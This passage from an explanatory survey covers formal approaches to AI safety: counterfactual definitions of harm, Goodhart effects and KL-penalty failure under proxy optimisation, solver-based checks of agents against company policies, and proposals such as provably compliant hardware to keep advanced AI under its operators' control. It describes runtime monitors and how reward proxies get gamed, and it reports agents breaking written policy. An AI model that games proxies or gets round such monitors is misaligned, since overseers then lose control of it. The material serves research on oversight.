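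For now, engineers can prove narrower claims about the robot. A runtime monitor could limit the robot's grip force and stop its arm whenever a hand comes within 30 centimetres. Both limits depend only on accurate measurements of force and distance and on an arm that can stop in time. The monitor would not guarantee that the egg lands in the bowl or that the robot never harms the cook, since "harm" is even harder to define than "in".

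## Do no harm: attempts at a mathematical definition

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how software agents that carry out orders on a computer could obey such a law. An agent told to bring disk use below 90%, for example, might do so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

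Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which assigns every state of the world a number for how good it is. But the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one, so they chose two simpler kinds of constraint instead.

### Constraints for a planning program

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. Let W₀ be the state at the start, W₁ to Wₙ the states after each action, and C a condition. The two constraints are:

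- dont-disturb(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ must still satisfy it in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): whatever satisfies C in W₀ must satisfy it again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself rules this out.

To protect documents, a user could write dont-disturb(f is on tape or f exists), where f stands for any file. This constraint overrides direct orders, so the agent must refuse a request that it can meet only by destroying a document. Direct orders override a restore constraint, however. With restore(f is compressed), the agent may uncompress old mail to search it but must compress it again afterwards.

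Both constraints protect only what was true at the start. If a file meant to be private is already readable by everyone, an agent told not to disturb the privacy of files doesn't have to restrict access to it. This limit also prevents any set of these constraints from being contradictory, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting the file paper.tex breaks the constraint above if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

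1. Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start.
2. Confront it, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances.
3. Evade it, by making another part of the constraint true.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The planner can't disavow the deletion, because paper.tex exists at the start, and can't confront it, because deleting a file always removes it. It can evade the threat by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must find another way to free space.

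The people instructing the agent have to list what it must not disturb, and the agent has no other definition of harm. For example, the constraint on documents would let it replace the contents of paper.tex with a blank page, since the file would still exist. Someone also has to list every effect of every action, which is related to the frame problem. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that actions have predictable effects, so the document would be lost if the tape were faulty.

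In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They especially doubted the inaction clause of Asimov's law, because an agent that had to prevent people from harming themselves might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for danger.

### Causal models and counterfactuals

A list of harms covers only those that someone thought of in advance. The most widely accepted general definition among philosophers is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) give rival mathematical definitions based on causal models.

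A causal model consists of variables and equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Background variables get their values from outside the model. To evaluate a counterfactual, an analyst infers the background variables from what actually happened, changes the action, and recalculates the outcome with the same background.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would have died and harms nobody. Treatment B saves 80% of all patients but kills the rest through a reaction unrelated to the illness. Their model has three independent background facts about each patient:

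- whether she is robust enough to recover untreated (50% are)
- whether her illness resists treatment A (40% do)
- whether she is allergic to treatment B (20% are)

An untreated patient survives if she is robust. With A, she survives if she is robust or her illness doesn't resist the treatment. With B, she survives if she is not allergic. Out of 100 patients, this gives:

| Patients | Untreated | With A | With B |
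|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 4 | die | die | die |

Both treatments save 80 patients. If a patient takes B and dies, she must have been allergic. Half of allergic patients are robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have lived untreated.

### Two definitions, two baselines

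Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen baseline action. Let y be the actual outcome of action a, y* an outcome that the baseline action might have produced for the same person, and U(y) how good an outcome is for her. The harm is:

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over all possible values of y*. If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and the baseline is no treatment, A harms nobody. B harms the ten patients in the second row, who die but would have lived untreated. The matching formula for benefit gives 30 patients for A and 40 for B. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30, the number of extra survivors compared with no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the baseline, so an agent that only maximises expected utility is indifferent between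 A and B.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d instead of a baseline action. It represents how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms her if both of these are true:

- The outcome's utility u is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one with utility u′.

*Quantifying Harm*, also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), defines the amount of harm as the largest value of min(d, u′) − u across the alternatives. Suppose a diner should leave a $20 tip but has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, because the most she could have left was $5.

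In the medical example, Beckers and colleagues take survival as the default and consider every available treatment. Treatment A then harms the 16 patients who die but would have lived with B. Treatment B harms all 20 patients who die after taking it. The four who would have died anyway count as harmed because the reaction kills them before the disease can.

| Definition | Harmed by A | Harmed by B | Harmed by no treatment |
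|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, baseline no treatment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues, default survival | 16 | 20 | 46 |

Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the baseline because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody, as the last column shows. An agent that only minimised harm would prefer no treatment to B, although 30 more patients would die. But Richens and colleagues recommend maximising U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. B then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent withholds B only if λ is above 3.

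Richens and colleagues object in turn that counting 16 patients as harmed by A goes against ordinary medical usage. Researchers normally compare a drug with a placebo, and do not call a drug harmful just because another would have worked better for some patients. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Richens and colleagues count only deaths that the treatment adds, whereas the other count also includes deaths that a better treatment would have prevented.

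### Failing to help

Someone thinks about giving a friend a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple counterfactual definition implies that keeping them was harmful. Richens and colleagues avoid this by using not giving the clubs as the baseline action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by setting the default utility to that of having no clubs. If the friend had already paid for the clubs, either baseline would change and keeping them would be harmful. Similarly, failing to tip a waiter may be harmful in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. The equations are the same in both countries, so the difference must come from the baseline.

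Beckers and colleagues argue that measuring harm against a baseline action can miss real harm. For example, a doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug, and the patient might have a rare reaction far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor's action is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline can differ from the recommended action. They would compare the drug with no drug to find out whether it harmed the patient.

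They also offer a counterexample to the default utility. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice harmed him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. If harm is instead measured against a baseline action for each person, Eve harms Bob and Alice only fails to help him.

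### Harm involving several agents

Suppose instead that Alice steals Bob's clubs, and that Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple definition implies that Alice did him no harm.

Beckers and colleagues solve this with Halpern's more refined definition of causation, which lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values when testing whether an action caused an outcome. Eve did not steal the clubs. If that is held fixed, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so her theft caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the part of Alice's influence that passes through Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which paths to ignore lets the analyst tailor the result.

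Richens and colleagues reply that Halpern's definition can attribute harm to the wrong person. In their example, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second marksman kills the soldier. Under Halpern's definition, the analyst may hold fixed the fact that the first marksman did not shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

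Whether an action counts as justified harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so the software considers only two options: doing nothing or steering into a safety fence. It chooses the fence, and the driver, Bob, suffers a minor injury instead of a severe one. If Bob's default is to be uninjured, the car harmed him, but the manufacturer can argue that the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the model removes the manufacturer's excuse. The definition shows exactly where they disagree, but settling the disagreement requires evidence about Bob's driving.

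### Risk spread over many people

Richens and colleagues calculate the harm to a group by adding up the expected harm to each member. A policy that is certain to injure one known person then counts the same as one that gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of the same injury. Many people would find the first policy much worse.

*Quantifying Harm* proposes two adjustments. One adds a penalty if the average harm within some group exceeds the average for the whole population by a set amount. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000. If they all live in one neighbourhood of 1,000 people, average harm there is 100 times the overall average, and the penalty applies. The groups must be listed in advance, much like the files in Weld and Etzioni's constraints.

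The other adjustment replaces each probability with a weight that reflects how people respond to risk. Beckers and colleagues imagine that a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and that driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Most people still prefer the faster trip, and giving such tiny probabilities a weight of zero reproduces their choice. But over ten million trips, the faster speed would cause about ten deaths rather than five, and a manufacturer using this weight would ignore the difference. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes exaggerate small risks instead, and leave policymakers to decide how far to follow public attitudes.

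The choice of default can also determine, before any calculation, whether an action counts as harmful. If a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients, maximising expected utility would favour doing so. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default, so killing him harms one person and leaving him alone harms nobody. If the default for the patients were survival, as in the example with treatments A and B, leaving him alone would harm all five.

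### What outcome data can't show

In a randomised trial, 80% of patients would survive with either treatment, A or B. The trial could not show how many patients B killed who would have lived untreated, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. But they can make up at most 20% of all patients, since they must be among both the 50% who would survive untreated and the 20% who die with treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest using such upper bounds when the causal model is unknown, and other researchers have proposed bounding harm across many competing theories. Here, though, the bound for A is also 20%, so the trial alone gives no reason to prefer A.

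The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* connects this to a recent debate about personalised medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average treatment effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl would estimate the probabilities of benefit and harm separately and could give more weight to harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that this approach again uses not treating the patient as the baseline, so they raise the same objections they made to Richens and colleagues.

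An engineer might try to avoid causal models by scoring a death after B as worse than a death after A. An agent trained on these scores would choose A. But suppose the treatments swap roles, so that A now kills 20% of patients through a reaction and B harmlessly cures 60% of those who would have died. The survival figures are the same as before, so the agent still chooses A. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that if an objective depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in the environment will make it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the baseline and preferences that depend to some extent on outcomes. It doesn't establish how likely such a change is. An agent that calculates harm explicitly would also make mistakes if its causal model were out of date.

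### Goodhart's law

Any formula for harm is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people or machines try to optimise it. For example, if a hospital judged doctors by the number of harmful drug reactions they recorded, doctors could improve their scores by treating fewer patients or keeping worse records. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy.

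Richens and colleagues found a milder case in a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Average symptom improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. Somewhat lower doses reduced expected harm, defined relative to taking no drug, by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. Average improvement is a good guide to the dose until the last few milligrams before its peak, where it rises slightly and harm rises steeply.

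*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a similar pattern in programs that learn from rewards. As a program optimises a proxy reward, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls. The paper measures the disagreement between the two rewards as an angle. If engineers know an upper limit on this angle, they can stop training before any true reward within that limit would begin to fall. However, they may stop too early and miss further gains in the true reward.

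Another common safeguard is to penalise a program for departing from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π₀(x) is the original probability of behaviour x and π(x) is the new one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reports a proof that this penalty can fail when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially. Some policy then has an arbitrarily high proxy reward but a low penalty and a low true reward.

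To see why, suppose the original program scores above s with probability 1/s². It scores above a million once in a trillion attempts, perhaps because of an error in the scoring. If the program is changed to score above a million once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is at least 1,000, but the penalty is only about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02. If it instead scores above a trillion once in a million attempts, the average rises to at least a million and the penalty falls to about 0.00004. If the results with extreme scores are worthless, the changed program is no more useful than the original.

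The penalty works much better when the tail is lighter. If the original probability of scoring above s were e⁻ˢ, the same increase to an average score of 1,000 would incur a penalty of about 1,000. Engineers can also cap the score, which removes the heavy tail, but the program may still learn to reach the cap in ways that nobody wanted.

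## Company rules for AI agents: from written policy to logic

Companies increasingly use language models to answer customers' questions and to work as agents. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a program that looks up a booking or pays a refund. Most companies already have written rules for this work, so an engineer writing a specification can start from the refund policy instead of a definition of harm.

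The simplest way to apply the rules is to include them in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that, with no other safeguard, 36.8% of the tool calls one agent made to change stored data broke the written policy, even under a lenient reading of a clause about asking for confirmation.

Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic or code, allows a stricter check. A language model translates the policy into logic once, and an SMT solver then checks each answer or action against that translation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks.

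### From a document to variables and rules

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service works. All but one of them work at AWS. Their example is a park's admission policy:

- Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- People over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
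- Visitors can pay up to half the admission fee with credits, which are worth a dollar each, cost 60 cents and come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A program splits the document into passages. In each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express, declares the variables they need and writes the rules. For example, the low-season price, which is 75% of the base fee, becomes "isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". Each variable has a description in English, such as "whether the admission day is in the low season". The program then merges variables from different passages if their descriptions are similar enough. If it fails to merge two variables that mean the same thing, a rule about one has no effect on the other.

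Someone who knows the policy can then check the rules. The service uses the solver to look for contradictions. It displays each rule in simple English produced from templates, so no language model can introduce new errors at this stage. It can also generate test cases and show what the rules imply in each one.

### From an answer to a verdict

When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C, using the variables from the policy. By default, the service continues only if all three translations support the same claim. If M stands for the rules, the main verdicts are:

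- **Valid:** M and P together imply C.
- **Invalid:** M and P together imply that C is false.
- **Satisfiable:** C could be true or false, depending on facts not given.
- **Impossible:** P contradicts M.

Suppose a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says she can't afford it. Without credits, her discount reduces the price from $37.50 to $22.50, but the processing fee and tax bring the total to $35.75. If she uses credits, her discount is smaller and the total before tax rises to about $38.13, but she can cover $15 of that with credits that cost her $9. She then spends about $32.13 before tax and $35.34 after it, which she can afford. The verdict is "satisfiable", and the service returns one case in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. Bayless and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude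 Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer directly, and both wrongly accepted it.

This verdict depends on what "final expense" means. If the tax applies to the $38.13 fee instead of the money she spends, the total with credits is $35.94 and the chatbot is right. The solver does the arithmetic correctly under either reading, but which reading it uses depends on how the language model translated the policy.

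### One sentence, three readings

Even a short rule can be ambiguous. Take a shop's policy that "Refunds are given within 30 days for unopened goods, unless faulty." Let d be the number of days since purchase, o mean that the customer has opened the item, f mean that it is faulty, and R mean that the shop owes a refund. The sentence has at least three reasonable readings:

1. Faulty goods are exempt from both conditions: R ⇔ (f or (d ≤ 30 and not o))
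2. Faulty goods are exempt only from the "unopened" condition: R ⇔ (d ≤ 30 and (not o or f))
3. The rule doesn't cover faulty goods at all: if not f, then R ⇔ (d ≤ 30 and not o)

A customer returns a faulty kettle on day 45, and the chatbot tells her that she is owed a refund. The solver's verdict is different under each reading:

| Reading | Refund for the kettle? | Verdict on the chatbot's answer |
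|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | valid |
| 2 | no | invalid |
| 3 | the rule leaves it open | satisfiable |

A solver can find cases like the kettle without anyone thinking of them first, by searching for cases on which two readings disagree. To compare the first two readings, an engineer gives the solver both formulas, calls their results R₁ and R₂, and adds the constraint R₁ ≠ R₂. The solver might find the case of a faulty item returned on day 31. If the engineer then excludes faulty items returned after day 30 and runs the search again, the solver finds no other case, which proves that the two readings differ only on such items. The shop's manager can then choose between the readings by deciding whether to refund those items.

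Automated Reasoning checks uses this technique when its translations of an answer disagree. It returns two of the translations and a case that fits one but not the other. However, the solver can only compare readings that a person or a model has already produced. If all three models produce translations in which faulty goods are always refundable, the service reports full confidence, even if the shop meant something else.

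Bayless and colleagues found similar problems in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model translated both passages as rules without exceptions. When a test case described a passenger who was refused boarding, the verdict was "impossible", and the service identified the two conflicting rules. The policy also offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but only the airline can decide whether passengers who still took the flight qualify, because the text doesn't make this clear.

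### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The closest figure in the evaluation by Bayless and colleagues is 99.2%, which measures something narrower than accuracy.

They started with questions and answers about British government policies. To create faulty answers, they removed a necessary condition, reversed the claim or combined contradictory conditions. They also included some questions that the documents couldn't answer. This gave 349 correct answers and 173 others, and the service checked each one three times, using policy rules that no person had reviewed:

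| | Service said "valid" | Any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 |
| Other answers | 13 | 506 |

Bayless and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. There were 13 wrongful approvals in 1,566 decisions, for a score of 99.2%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. The tested service failed to confirm 884 of 1,047 correct answers, or 84%. Of the 176 answers it approved, 13 were wrong, or about 7%. If accuracy means the share of decisions that were right, it was 42.7%.

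Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The service approved 2.5% of the wrong answers, so its soundness would be 97.5% if the chatbot were always wrong and 100% if it were always right.

In a later version of the paper with the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness score by withholding approval. They defend the measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often a customer will receive a wrongly approved answer. On a slightly larger test, soundness was 99.4%, and the service confirmed 14.9% of correct answers. They compared this with having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each answer three times and approving it only if all three judgements agreed. That method confirmed 32.4% of correct answers but produced 30 wrongful approvals, compared with the service's 10. Whether the solver is worth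 using therefore depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than an unnecessary referral to staff.

A company can also send an unconfirmed answer back to the chatbot for revision, along with the solver's explanation. An and colleagues report that, on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service judged valid from 9% to 46%. This increase doesn't show how many of the revised answers were correct, because the only judge was the service itself. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

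Human review of the rules seems to help. After reviewers spent several person-hours on the Ryanair policy, the share of correct answers that the service confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrongful approvals fell from two to none. But this test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers had used some of them while correcting the rules. Longer documents are also harder to review, and one of 274 pages produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

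### Independent evidence on translation

Both evaluations come from the company that sells the service, and the test data are not public. Outside researchers have studied the same translation problem with other tools. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a tool that translates English into temporal logic. It also examines existing benchmarks and removes 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. High scores on such benchmarks may therefore be a poor measure of how well a translator works. In the paper's work on laws, the biggest obstacle was missing vocabulary, since a translator can't express a condition that has no defined variable.

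Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test translations of two Texas legal codes into logic without a correct answer to compare them with. A language model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error, but the formulas can also match when the translation is wrong. For example, if the model adopts reading 1 of the refund rule when the shop meant reading 2, it may write "faulty goods are always refundable" in English and then reproduce the same formula.

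People also need help understanding what a formal policy allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that control who can use files and services in cloud systems. They found that language models explained these rules fluently but imprecisely. Their tool computes which requests a policy allows and uses a language model only to simplify the description, rejecting any simplification that differs too much from the computed result. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%.

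AWS has moved towards automating the repairs. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. The result depends on those tests. If none of the shop's tests includes a faulty item returned after day 30, readings 1 and 2 will pass the same tests.

### Rules on actions

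It is easier to check what an agent does than what it writes. A tool call already has a name and a list of values, such as "Transfer, $100, Bob", so no model has to translate it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules about such calls. Each rule has three main parts:

- **Trigger:** the event that activates the rule, such as a bank transfer that the agent is about to make.
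- **Check:** the conditions under which the rule applies, such as that the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** what happens next, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

This rule lets the agent send money to the user's son Bob without approval but requires approval to pay a new colleague also named Bob. It works only if the program that checks for family members can tell the two Bobs apart.

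Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They report that rules written in it stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs from agents that write and run code. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented the violations in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

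However, Wang and colleagues wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules handle unlisted risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, those rules caught 87% of the risky code and about 71% of the robot's hazardous tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios.

### Proving a plan before acting

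A rule that blocks a bad action can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a plan first and then verify it. The plan is a short program that lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch. The specification consists of formulas about sequences of calls. For example, an airline's rule that agents may cancel only unused bookings becomes:

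- for every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger had not flown

Suppose an agent plans to look up a booking and cancel it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through the plan and finds one that cancels the booking without checking whether the passenger has flown. It rejects the plan, and the agent has up to eight attempts to repair it. Dafny also checks that each call meets the tool's requirements and that the plan can't reach a dead end.

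Since the agent may depart from its plan, a runtime monitor checks each call against the same formulas. The plan is still useful for "eventually" requirements, such as a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, because a monitor can block a forbidden call but can't make the agent perform one it has omitted. A proof can establish before the agent runs that every path through the plan reads the file back after writing it, and this guarantee holds as long as the agent follows the plan.

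He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, and the costs are per task:

| Tasks | Success, no safeguard | Success, AgentSpec | Success, Soteria | Cost, no safeguard | Cost, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
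| Retail orders | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria costs more to run in conversations because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. For file tasks, one plan is enough and avoids wasted steps. The AgentSpec figures come from a competing system's developers, so they are not a neutral test of AgentSpec.

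Soteria's agents broke no rules in any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models. This is less surprising given that the monitor blocks every call that would violate the formulas He and colleagues used to count violations. Most of the protection comes from the monitor. In a separate test on the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plans reduced violations from 27 to 24, breaking plans into reusable parts reduced them to 22, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

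The method still relies on the formulas being correct. A language model drafted them, and people spent a few hours on each set of tasks checking and completing them. When He and colleagues reviewed the results, they still found missing and incorrect formulas, which they corrected. They also assume that the tools behave as described, and the monitor halts the agent if a tool's output contradicts its description.

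### Exact rules and vague words

A correct formula about tool calls can be weaker than the policy behind it. The cancellation formula above requires an earlier check but not a recent one, so an agent can satisfy it by checking in the morning and cancelling in the evening, after the flight has left. Another of Soteria's formulas requires a refund amount to depend on data from the reservation, which on its own would allow a refund of twice the fare.

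Some rules depend on information that doesn't appear in the calls. If an agent must get the customer's consent before changing a booking, whether the call is allowed depends on the preceding conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore has a second language model read the whole conversation before any call that changes data. This model can recognise a customer's "yes, go ahead", but it can also misread one, so the check has no formal guarantee.

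A rule such as "never send a misleading email" is harder to formalise. An engineer can write "misleading → do not send", and a solver will apply it perfectly, but a person or a language model still has to decide whether the email is misleading. Like most everyday terms, "misleading" has no definition that covers every case. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) leaves such clauses as ordinary text for a language model to judge and combines the judgements with a solver's reasoning about the rest.

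Even with a proof, checking an agent against company rules still depends on translating those rules correctly. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a company's rules into a specification, then writes a program to check the agent's actions and a proof in Lean that the program matches the specification. One such program checks where an agent sends the refund for a cancelled order. The proof rules out a mismatch between the program and the specification, but the same model wrote both, and the proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the company meant.

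The refund rule for the kettle has the same weakness, even after the manager has chosen a reading. Its formula is exact, but an agent that sets f to "true" whenever a customer describes a fault will refund working kettles. The shop could instead have an employee inspect the kettle and record the result, and let the agent take f only from that record. The monitor could then enforce the rule without relying on a language model's judgement, but customers would have to wait for the inspection.

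## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about the effects of advanced AI on the world

A company's refund rules cover a few kinds of tool call, but some researchers want proofs about much larger effects, such as that an AI system will never escape its operators' control or help anyone make a biological weapon. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and with even more capable systems. Nobody can count on outwitting such a system, so these researchers look for limits that hold however clever it is.

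*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with agreed safety rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or break the laws of physics, and that proofs take little computation to check. An AI might talk an inspector into approving a dangerous program, but it can't produce a valid proof that the program obeys a rule it breaks.

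### Programs that carry their own proofs

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it satisfies a specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The original applications involved modest properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another.

Suppose a company sells a new controller for the water tank. The tank's computer already stores the rule that the valve may open only at 90 litres or below, along with a small proof checker. The company sends its program with a proof that the program follows the rule. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program. The owner doesn't have to trust the company, or the AI that may have written both the program and the proof. The computer can keep a record of the programs it has checked, so it needs to check each one only once.

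Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, while AI systems find the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. In 2023, writing the code and proving it correct still took enormous human effort, as the developers of seL4 had found. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to change this, partly because in 2022 a Meta system had proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of machine-checked proofs. Machine proof has advanced a great deal since then.

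They also point out how much a prover gains by splitting a problem. If each step of a proof offers two choices, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-step proofs. A prover that correctly guesses a halfway point has to search only two sets of 2²⁰ (about 2.1 million in total).

### Getting knowledge out of a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of these programs to be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model seem too messy to verify. They think neural networks are successful because they learn so well. A small change to one of a network's parameters usually has a small effect on its output, so training can improve the network gradually, whereas changing one character of an ordinary program is more likely to break it. But they argue that once training has found a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently.

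An AI could write this code itself, much as a physicist can write an equation for the path of a thrown ball. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI with human-level abilities could describe its own knowledge so fully, in which case this approach might arrive too late. Alternatively, researchers or another AI could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to reconstruct the method a trained network uses.

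As a test, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network to sort lists and then asking researchers to recover a sorting algorithm from the network alone. A verifier could check the recovered program against the definition of sorting, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a language model should do, so even if researchers translated a model completely into readable code, the verifier would have no full specification to check it against.

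### Machines that refuse to act

Requiring programs to carry proofs has no effect on someone whose computer doesn't enforce the requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also propose provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and machines that can't act until they have checked that the action is allowed. They call the formal rules for this check a provable contract. A contract might require a proof, or a digital signature from an authorised body. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by specifying who may vote on them.

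A chip could be built to stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. It could also need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by ceasing to issue them. To resist physical attack, a device could erase its cryptographic keys whenever its sensors detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this safeguard would give attackers an easy way to disable equipment.

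They illustrate the idea with terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their proposal, the chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. Terrorists who got past one barrier would still face the others. But they could avoid these checks if they could buy unrestricted versions of the equipment, so the plan depends on enforcing a common standard worldwide.

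Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated.

This is correct in principle for an isolated computer, because someone could check every state. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. An attacker may have just as much trouble finding a flaw. Outside the computer, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave out a relevant fact. For example, nobody could prove that the tank won't overflow without the premise that an open valve admits at most 10 litres a minute, even if the pipe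 is too narrow to overfill it.

### A general definition

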